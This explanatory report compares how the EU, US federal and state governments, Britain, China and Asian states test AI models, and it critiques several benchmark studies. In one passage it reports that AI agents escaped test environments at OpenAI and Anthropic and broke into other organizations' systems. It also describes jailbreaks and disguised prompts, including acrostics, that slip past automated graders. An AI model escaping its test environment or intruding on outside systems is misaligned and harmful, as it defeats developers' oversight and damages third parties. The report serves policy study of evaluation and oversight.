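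ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described outside testing as an obligation of the AI Act itself. However, Article 55 of the Act doesn't mention outside testers. The detailed requirement is in the Code, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code has some room to argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

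Developers' freedom to choose tests may also be temporary. Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols", and developers may rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical text whose followers are presumed to comply with the law. The standard could prescribe particular tests, although the law doesn't require it to include a pass mark.

### What Brussels can do about a bad result

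Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and require corrective measures, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WSGR. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines followed on 10 August. They cover, among other things, how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

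The Commission is also paying for tests that developers do not choose. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, also from the Future of Life Institute, describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Five cover the Code's four named risks and "sociotechnical" risks. The contractors are to work out risk scenarios and thresholds with the AI Office and build new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice. Keeping the questions secret would prevent developers from training their models on them, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

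A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* says the consortium will use red-teaming to test how much AI developments might help bad actors. One member, SecureBio (2026), will write the biological evaluations and had earlier won a contract for such work from the American centre, CAISI. Brussels and Washington will therefore share a source for some of their questions on biological weapons, despite having very different legal powers. The consultancy Technopolis Group and its partners are developing the sociotechnical evaluations, so the Commission's own testing will go beyond weapons, hacking and runaway systems.

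The AI Office began enforcement on 24 August 2026 by sending its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That summer, AI agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into other organizations' systems. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson warned that Brussels could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In early November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from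 the press.

Legal specialists doubt that the Act covers those incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official countered that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the European market. The dispute matters for testing because evaluations of dangerous capabilities can themselves cause harm, and the most revealing ones often happen before release.

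In November, Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step, so the Commission had yet to use its strongest powers in these cases. Staff numbers may limit how far it can go. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can check whether a company reached 90%, but deciding whether a developer's biological threshold is too lenient takes specialists, whom AI companies also want to hire.

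### American federal tests depend on agreements

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and President Trump's AI Action Plan then gave it much of its current role. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI's main tasks include assessing the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It must also look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could result from using adversaries' AI, and publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

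Only part of this is safety testing in the usual sense. The number of people who download a Chinese model doesn't show whether it is dangerous. The search for foreign influence is partly a test of political content, and CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek counted misleading Communist Party narratives. The American government therefore tests political answers too, at least when the model comes from a rival country. Separate federal criteria on political neutrality apply to models that agencies buy.

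To test American models, CAISI relies on agreements with their developers. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

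Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so the tests mostly measure what the models can do. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so CAISI can ask about weapons in more detail than a university could. Because classified questions and results are not public, outsiders cannot judge whether those tests were hard enough.

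CAISI uses public benchmarks and private ones that it builds with universities and other federal agencies. It also works with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. (CAISSI is the centre's new name, short for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran about 30 leading models on the set. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they had identified a possible dangerous use.

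Scale's research lead said the aim was partly to find out how much uplift a novice could get. A question set alone can't establish that, because it has no comparison group. DualChem is a useful first step because it can show whether a model has knowledge of dual-use chemistry and whether it shares that knowledge. The results came with no score at which a developer would have to hold back a model, which shows how far American testing is from a prescribed pass mark.

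In August 2026, weeks after the agents' break-ins, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or when companies would begin using it. The public and companies outside the scheme therefore could not tell whether the framework contained a threshold. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on institutional faith without verifiable evidence, a criticism that also applies to an undisclosed framework.

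A bad result in a federal test has no automatic legal consequence. NIST writes of "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to fix a problem or delay a release. The government does have some leverage as a customer. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI.

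The centre's position is also insecure. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé, reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has lost staff and has no permanent director. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Either way, a voluntary testing programme that doesn't publish its results puts little outside pressure on companies that do badly.

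### American states require companies to publish their plans

Some of the duties missing at federal level exist in state law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of the forms that the law lists:

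- expert-level help with creating or releasing CBRN weapons
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human committed it, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

That definition leaves out most of what Chinese question banks cover. For example, a chatbot that gave biased answers to every user would not meet it. It is also narrower than the Code's because it omits mass manipulation. It lists cyberattacks separately only when the model acts without meaningful oversight, whereas the Code also covers hackers who use a model as a tool.

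According to Zhang and colleagues, the law requires a developer to explain in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take when a model passes a threshold. The developer therefore writes the tests and sets the thresholds, much as it does under the Code. The state can penalize a developer that breaks its published promises, but the law sets no minimum score and requires no independent audit. This leaves a cautious developer with more promises it could be penalized for breaking than a careless one has, unless customers and journalists read the frameworks and object to weak ones.

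New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to describe in detail how they will evaluate whether their models could cause catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

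A presidential order of December 2025 sought to limit state AI laws. Zhang and colleagues point out that federal authorities generally can't override such laws without an act of Congress, so for now the strongest American testing duties on developers come from the states. These states require a company to explain what it will test, but largely leave the quality of the tests to the company.

### Britain's change from safety to security

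The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter noted that Britain has a well-funded testing body, UK AISI, but no regulation for it to enforce. They still presented it as a model for Brussels because its head-hunting, higher pay and faster recruitment had attracted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers give UK AISI access by agreement. It can publish an alarming result or advise ministers, but it can't stop a release. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill that would change this.

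The institute has built its stock of tests partly by buying them. In 2024, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), offered £950,000 for research on dual-use chemistry and biology under the title *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*. A contract notice by AISI (2025) gives the institute's mission as "minimising the surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. According to the notice, the research unit wanted outside programs that assess dangerous capabilities so that it could "massively increase" the number of tests. Britain tests safeguards as well as capabilities. The notice also describes work on whether models comply with harmful requests and on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's refusals.

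In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

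The institute was already running chemistry and biology tests, so the change narrowed its remit more than it redirected it. The change affected discrimination, the largest group in China's quotas, most, because the government removed it from the focus of its main testing body. Ministers may still have considered bias harmful. Equality and data protection laws apply to companies that use AI, and a government can leave discrimination to those laws while its testing institute works on weapons. But anyone comparing question sets will learn little about bias from the British institute's results.

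Britain still asks for tests of how models influence people. In a procurement worth an estimated £19.5 million, DSIT asked suppliers for evaluations and human studies on persuasion, as well as chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, criminal misuse and safeguards. The persuasion work, like the EU's concern with harmful manipulation, is about what a model can do to people's beliefs, not whether it gives an approved account of history.

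### Language, culture and consumers in Asian guidance

Some other Asian governments give more weight to everyday harms without adopting China's political categories. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a red-teaming exercise in late 2024 in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, in English and regional languages. Its 2025 draft starter kit for testing AI applications covers false answers, undesirable content, data leaks and resistance to adversarial prompts. A business that runs a customer-service chatbot is far more likely to encounter these problems than to encounter a novice trying to make a bioweapon.

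Japan's AI Safety Institute published a voluntary evaluation guide in 2024. Its ten perspectives include toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, explainability, and high-risk or unintended uses. South Korea has gone further with a binding law, the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. Operators of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The law sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, where mistakes can harm people directly.

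These examples are evidence against a simple division in which China worries about content and Western governments worry about catastrophe. A government can object to insulting or discriminatory output for reasons that have little to do with protecting its own authority. Singapore also has a practical reason to test in several languages, because an English question set can miss slurs and stereotypes that local users would recognize at once.

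### A fixed mark or a duty to assess

China's standard and the European Code both let developers write their own questions. They differ mainly in what the authorities decide beforehand. Chinese officials set the topics, a recommended number of questions for each, and the passing score. The Code's drafters named four dangers and set demanding rules for scientific quality, but they let the developer choose the threshold.

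A small model, no more capable than many that people can download for free, might give unacceptable answers to 150 of 1,000 sampled questions about history, discrimination and commerce. Its qualified rate would be 85%, so it would fail in China, but Article 55 would not apply to it. A frontier model might give acceptable answers to 995 of the 1,000 questions and accurate, usable help with a biological weapon in the other five. Its qualified rate would be 99.5%, well above China's minimum, but under the Code those five answers could be enough to stop the release if they meant that a malicious novice now had a realistic chance of success.

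A numerical pass mark suits failures that are frequent but individually mild. A small company can see when it has done enough, and a regulator can check the result cheaply. For rare and severe failures, a duty to assess risks is more suitable because companies must consider how bad the worst result could be. This duty also allows the tests to change as models improve.

A developer free to make these choices can respond to commercial pressure by picking an easy test, putting little effort into drawing out the model's abilities or setting its risk tier just above the latest score. The Code tries to prevent this with outside evaluators, safety margins and written reasons, but these safeguards work only if the AI Office has the staff and the will to reject a poor argument. A fixed threshold is at least known to everyone, though a company can game that too, by writing easier questions or training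 on the ones it expects.

Zhang and colleagues see a global convergence around frontier safety policies, and governments are naming increasingly similar dangers. China's Framework 2.0, the European Code and California's law all mention weapons and loss of control, but the legal force behind them differs. In China these dangers appear in non-binding guidance, while the EU and California attach duties to them. US federal and British testers work on these dangers but cannot make a developer act.

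| Jurisdiction | Legal force | Risks named | Who writes the questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Recommended standard that supports a compulsory filing | 31 content risks, including threats to political order, discrimination and commercial violations; none specifically on CBRN weapons or help with hacking | The provider; officials reportedly ask their own questions during filing | 90% qualified rate; reference marks of 95% and 5% for refusals |
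| European Union | Binding duties; the Code is one voluntary way to comply | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, plus other systemic risks | The developer and outside evaluators; contractors are building private tests for the Commission | None; the developer sets and justifies risk tiers |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary agreements | National-security capabilities, including hacking; security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models | CAISI, other agencies, universities and contractors; also public benchmarks | None published |
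| California | Binding since January 2026 | CBRN help, cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models, loss of control | The developer | None; the developer sets thresholds |
| New York | Binding from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk from misuse or loss of control | The developer | None |
| Britain | No testing duty; access by agreement | Chemical and biological misuse, cyber and criminal misuse, persuasion, weak safeguards | UK AISI and its suppliers | None |
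| South Korea | Binding since January 2026 | Risks of very large systems; harm from high-impact uses | The operator | None |
| Japan | Voluntary guidance | Toxic output, misinformation, unfairness, privacy and others | The organization that tests | None |
| Singapore | Voluntary guidance | False answers, undesirable content, data leaks, adversarial prompts; cultural bias in its red-teaming exercise | The company that tests; participants in government exercises | None |

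## Counting what question sets ask about

A government can name a risk in its rules even if few test questions cover it. Several research groups have therefore sorted test questions, or the policy texts behind them, by topic and counted how often each topic appears. These counts are a fair measure of attention if the reader knows which texts were included and who chose the topic labels.

### Six public benchmarks and the EU's list of dangers

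In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks into 22 categories based on the EU's Code of Practice. Thirteen categories are capabilities, or things a model can do, such as finding ways to break into computers. The other nine are propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as making up facts.

To choose the benchmarks, the researchers read what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google had published about their own testing. They left out coding and mathematics tests and kept five sets:

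- MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects
- BBQ, which looks for social bias
- CommonsenseQA, on everyday reasoning
- BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks
- TruthfulQA, which tries to draw out common falsehoods

They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer set written by experts came closer to the regulators' concerns.

Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the questions and could give each one several labels. To check its accuracy, human experts first labelled 597 questions by hand. Gemini found 76% of the capability labels the experts had assigned, and 78% of the capability labels it assigned were right. The figures for propensities were 83% and 85%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat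 worse.

| EU category | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
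| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Autonomous AI research and development | 0 | 0% |

The last column gives each benchmark equal weight, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count for as much as MMLU's 115,700. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have more than one label. Prandi and colleagues describe them as shares of the questions relevant to regulation, but dividing by all the questions in each benchmark reproduces the figures.

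They conclude that public benchmarks alone cannot supply the evidence the Code calls for, which seems right. A developer that reported only these six scores would tell the AI Office almost nothing about weapons, hacking or loss of control. Their bolder suggestion, that developers are "flying blind" on dangerous capabilities, doesn't follow from the count.

One reason is the choice of benchmarks. BBQ supplies 96% of the questions on bias, and without it the average share for bias falls from 17.2% to about 2%. Adding a seventh benchmark entirely about biological weapons would have raised the share for CBRN from 0.004% to about 14%. The researchers' own table of tests that developers disclose lists SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but SecureBio isn't among the six benchmarks they counted.

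Developers and governments also run tests that they don't publish. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge the confidential evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo, but argue that private testing does nothing for public accountability. This is a reasonable complaint about disclosure, but in making it they concede that the zeros in the table describe only six public sets, not all testing.

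The validation is also weaker than the kappa values suggest. At the rate Gemini found CBRN questions, only about one in twenty samples of 597 questions would contain one, so the human check provides almost no evidence of whether Gemini recognizes them. The true number of such questions could be well above 17 and still be tiny, so this weakness affects the exact counts more than the main finding.

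Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model uses its capabilities in harmful ways, and the same number as tests of hallucination. A labelling error seems likelier than Prandi and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the exam's designers gave the risk of harmful behaviour high priority. It is hard to see how three-quarters of a set of expert exam questions could test a model's willingness to do harm. Only 30 questions in the hand-labelled sample came from this exam, so an error confined to it would have lowered the overall agreement only slightly.

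The researchers then grouped the categories under the Code's four named risks. This grouping is their own, because the Code doesn't link its lists in this way. They report coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is inflated because nearly all of it comes from hallucination and bias, and a factual error such as a wrong date isn't manipulation. The small figures are inflated too. Of the 844 labels under loss of control, 813 come from a category on misalignment with human values, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

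The 22 categories may also follow a draft of the Code rather than the text published in July 2025. Using the published text could change some labels, but MMLU would still not test self-replication.

### A taxonomy drawn from laws and company policies

Prandi and colleagues started with questions and looked for the regulators' categories in them. An earlier project, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), built its categories from the rules, which also allows the rules to be compared with one another. Its researchers, mostly at American universities, read eight government policies and 16 company policies line by line, without using language models, which they feared would invent categories. The government texts were the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese documents, including the February 2024 version of the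 generative AI requirements.

The result has four levels, with 314 specific risks grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then four. Of the 45 categories, the EU and Chinese texts each cover 23 and the American order covers 20 (one passage has 16). The paper states that all three jurisdictions share seven categories but names ten, including automated decision-making, advice in regulated fields such as medicine, privacy violations, discrimination and unfair market practices. Even if ten is right, at least half of each jurisdiction's categories are not shared by all three.

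The differences are roughly what one would expect from the rules. Only the Chinese texts mention disrupting social order, which includes subverting state authority. Only the American order mentions harm to workers, such as intrusive surveillance. Only the EU's AI Act covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or economic situation. Company policies differ by country in the same way. Of the nine companies, only the two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Baidu, had policies that mentioned disrupting social order.

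Two of the researchers' choices affect how well the taxonomy measures priorities. They counted every risk a text mentions, including those in the non-binding explanatory recitals of EU law. When they counted only risks that come with mandatory requirements in the AI Act, the EU's total fell from 23 categories to seven. They also left out companies' frontier safety policies, because they wanted legal prohibitions comparable with government ones. Anyone who used the taxonomy to judge companies' concern about catastrophe would therefore underestimate it.

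The total of 314 risks also depends partly on how the researchers combined categories. They counted each pairing of a discriminatory activity with one of 20 protected characteristics as a separate risk, which produced 60 discrimination risks. They did the same for privacy with types of sensitive data, which produced another 72. Discrimination and privacy together make up 42% of the list, but that share doesn't measure how concerned governments and companies are about them.

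### AIR-Bench 2024 and what came after it

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-Bench 2024*, turned the taxonomy into a question set. They first checked three leading sets of the time against the 45 categories:

- HarmBench covered 12 of the 45, with an emphasis on catastrophic risks.
- HEx-PHI covered 23.
- SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older sets, covered 32.

Eight categories appeared in none of the three question sets. They included automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, discouraging people from voting, and disrupting social order. The absence of questions about disrupting social order is good evidence that these sets barely covered a central Chinese concern. It is not evidence that research differs between countries, because a team led from Shanghai AI Laboratory built one of the sets, SALAD-Bench.

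For each of the 314 risks, language models drafted prompts and people edited them over several rounds. The models then produced variants in slang or with an appeal to authority, such as a claim that experts approve of the request. This gave 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per risk. GPT-4o graded the replies using separate instructions for each risk. Five of the researchers also graded 1,716 replies, and their grades closely matched GPT-4o's, with a kappa of 0.86. An earlier grader that used the same instructions throughout had a reported kappa of 0.69.

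Refusal rates for 22 models ranged from 15% for Databricks' DBRX Instruct to 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku. No model consistently refused prompts across the risks named by the EU, the United States or China. On the 11 categories that Zeng and colleagues mapped to the AI Act's high-risk and prohibited uses, even the Claude 3 models averaged only about 71%. Older versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo refused more than 60% of the prompts covered by OpenAI's own policies, while the newest version refused less than 40%.

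Much of the apparent failure came from requests that many people would want a model to answer. Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of prompts for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law. The grader gave no credit for warnings, so a reply with medical advice scored the same whether or not it also told the user to see a doctor. The set had no harmless prompts to balance this, unlike China's required question banks.

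An average over all the prompts also includes refusals that many users would not call safety. A model gains credit for refusing to help someone hack a power grid and for refusing to help someone challenge state authority. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* notes that Chinese pressure on companies to prevent some of these "risks" amounts to censorship. The results for each category are far more useful across borders than the overall score, because a reader in Germany can ignore the categories that only the Chinese government asks for.

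AIR-Bench is now mainly of historical interest. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the rules behind it have changed. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, China replaced its February 2024 document with a national standard, and the EU's Code did not exist when the researchers built the taxonomy. Yu and colleagues use it as a worked example in their review of safety benchmarks. They credit it with making clear whose values define harm, but object that it tests single exchanges with a model in isolation and gives no way to estimate risk in actual use from a refusal rate.

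The question set in *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest thing to a successor. It was built from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions and covers 13 language settings, including Chinese, Arabic, Turkish and Canadian French. The earlier team had not used language models on the rules, whereas Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 extract them, each in its original language. When they repeated the extraction five times for five languages, all the risk categories and 98.6% of the detailed rules had the same meaning each time. Legal professionals who read the sources in their own language also judged the extracted rules faithful.

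BabelSafe contains about 51,000 items, 20,000 of them for testing. It mainly tests guardrail models, which are filters that label a request or reply as safe or unsafe, so its scores don't show how a chatbot would answer. Each language also has its own categories and rules. If a filter does better in Korean than in German, that may be because the Korean rules are easier to apply.

Five language models labeled each item, and the researchers kept only the items on which at least four agreed. Human annotators then agreed with the remaining labels 81.6% of the time. Discarding the disputed items makes the labels more consistent, but it probably removes many of the cases in which national rules are hardest to interpret, which are the ones a regulator would most like to see.

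### What Chinese researchers' sets contain

Chinese academic question sets test different things, and their topics alone don't reliably show how they differ. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English to test what a model knows about safety. CHiSafetyBench has a layered list of Chinese risks and tests whether a model recognizes a risk and whether it refuses. CValues emphasizes responsibility under local social norms. ChineseSafe and JailBench add disguised wording, such as characters replaced by others that sound the same.

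China's filing rules are about what a model writes when users ask it questions in a chat. A multiple-choice set can't show this, even for the same questions, because it only records whether the model picks the approved option.

Yang and colleagues built C-SafeQA to grade models' full answers. They work mainly at the Chinese speech and AI company iFLYTEK and a related security firm. They broke an internal safety policy down into 269 specific risks and wrote one question and one statement for each, 538 prompts in all. They then created another 8,877 prompts by disguising the originals with 21 methods, including changes to the wording, script and structure of the text. Four Chinese models (one each from Alibaba's Qwen family, Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax) answered every prompt. Several language models labelled the replies, and three safety experts audited samples of them.

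| Prompts | Number | Unsafe answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 538 | 0.93% to 3.35% |
| Disguised | 8,877 | 11.68% to 30.05% |
| All | 9,415 | 11.06% to 28.43% |

The disguised prompts are based on the same 269 risks as the plain ones, so a count by topic would barely distinguish the two groups. Yet the disguises raised the rate of unsafe answers roughly tenfold. Because 94% of the prompts are disguised, the overall figure mostly measures resistance to disguises.

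C-SafeQA's rule on translation and rewriting is typical of a content test. A model that faithfully translates or reformats a text that breaks the policy has given an unsafe answer, even if the user supplied the text, because the service has reproduced it. In an uplift test, this would usually be a minor failure, since the user already had the material.

Yang and colleagues also ran seven automated graders on the same answers, and none was best at both catching unsafe replies and not flagging safe ones. All seven missed more unsafe answers when the prompt hid its meaning in an acrostic, in which certain characters of each line spell out a message. Researchers who rely on automated graders may overestimate how well a model resists these prompts.

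Outsiders can download the prompts, answers and labels, so they can count what the questions are about and recompute the scores. They can't see which detailed rule made a particular answer unsafe, because the internal policy is private. This seriously limits attempts to separate political sensitivity from physical danger, since both get the same label, "unsafe".

Some Chinese testing is not about content. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology runs attack-code tests. A claim about "what China tests" based only on chatbot question sets would omit these tests.

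### The words around "safety" in policy texts

Governments' own texts are another place to look for priorities. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined official AI policy documents from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and measured which words appear close to "safety" or its Chinese equivalent, 安全. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

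NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means they only appear together.

The word most closely tied to "safety" in the EU texts was "health" (0.517). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts it was "stability" (0.242), followed by "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225), while "filing" scored 0.196.

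Guo and Zhang argue from this that the three governments use the same words for different things. In their view, the EU regulates a product it can certify, the United States an engineering system it can improve, and China a service that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and think it makes coordination far harder than a difference in values would.

The pattern fits the rules, but the evidence is weaker than the argument needs. Each occurrence of a word normally falls within 15 overlapping windows. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows of the American texts, which suggests a single mention. By the same calculation, "filing" occurs about three times and "stability" about nine times in the Chinese texts, while "health" occurs about 65 times in the EU texts. The European result is therefore fairly solid, but a change to one sentence could eliminate the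 American one.

"Filing" is also less prominent than Guo and Zhang suggest in their summary. It ranks eleventh in their full list, behind words such as "principles" and "grading", but they include it in the summary among five leading terms for China.

The scores also don't measure which government associates safety most closely with one idea. The Chinese texts use 安全 so often that many words would appear near it by chance, and the formula discounts for that. Of the 135 windows containing "stability", 128 (95%) also contain 安全, while 715 of the 975 windows containing "health" (73%) also contain "safety", yet "health" gets more than double the score.

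The study treats "safety" and "security" as two words in English but one in Chinese. Governments everywhere tend to mention stability when they write about security, so part of the Chinese result may come from this difference in translation. A fairer test would merge the two words in the English texts and count again. As Guo and Zhang acknowledge, a policy text records what officials intend, which may differ from what they enforce.

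### Why a large count may mean little

A question labelled with a topic may not test that topic. Prandi and colleagues found 9,502 questions on handling several kinds of media, such as text and images, which made this by far the best-covered capability in their study. Most of these questions contained only text, such as a geometry problem that described a diagram in words, so a model that had never processed an image could answer them.

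The hallucination count has a similar problem. MMLU supplies more than four-fifths of the questions under that heading because any wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination, though guessing wrongly on an exam is different from inventing a source. TruthfulQA contributes only 738 questions, but they were written to provoke false statements and are better evidence of hallucination than 88,648 exam questions.

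A count also doesn't measure severity. In AIR-Bench, a request to decide whether a fictional customer qualifies for a loan and a request to plan a murder each count once. A researcher could weight the questions by how much harm a bad answer would cause, but the Chinese, EU and US governments might disagree about the weights too.

Question counts also tend to understate the effort that goes into testing for the most dangerous capabilities, above all in countries whose testing bodies keep those tasks secret. Exam questions are easy to write or copy, and a computer can grade thousands of them in minutes. To test whether a model would evade its overseers, researchers have to build a realistic environment, give the model tools and study what it does, perhaps for hours. Ten such tasks could take more work than 10,000 quiz questions, and one successful escape would be more alarming than any number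 of wrong answers about history.

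## Tests of political and historical answers

A count of topics doesn't show which answers the tester wants, because two governments can ask a model the same political question and reward opposite replies. For example, if the question is what happened in Beijing on the night of 3 June 1989, one model might reply that soldiers fired on unarmed civilians and killed hundreds of people or more. Another might reply that the government acted firmly to end a riot and so protected the stability that later made China rich.

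A grader who applies the Chinese standard can fail the first reply for harming the national image, one of the standard's 31 risks, and will probably pass the second. On CAISI's political question set, by contrast, a model scores lower for repeating a Communist Party narrative, so the second reply does badly and the first does well. If a third model declined to answer, its reply would contain no listed risk and no Party narrative, so it could pass both checks, although the Chinese standard limits refusals in a separate test.

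### CAISI's count of Party narratives

American officials were testing Chinese models' answers to political questions before CAISI published any results. Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) describes a government memo on how the State and Commerce Departments were asking the models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's line. CAISI published its own results on 30 September 2025 in its evaluation of DeepSeek, which also compared performance, cost and security.

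The political part used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in both languages, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The questions come with "narrative flags" marking the talking points that a grader looks for in the answer. CAISI calls the result a "CCP alignment score" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party) and defines it as the average percentage of talking points the model aligns with per question.

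If a question has four official talking points attached, an answer that agrees with one of them scores 25%. An average of 26% could therefore come from a model that agrees with about a quarter of the talking points in every answer, or from one that agrees with all of them on about a quarter of the questions and none on the rest. Press reports blurred the distinction between answers and talking points. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes four times as many misleading "responses", whereas NIST counts narratives.

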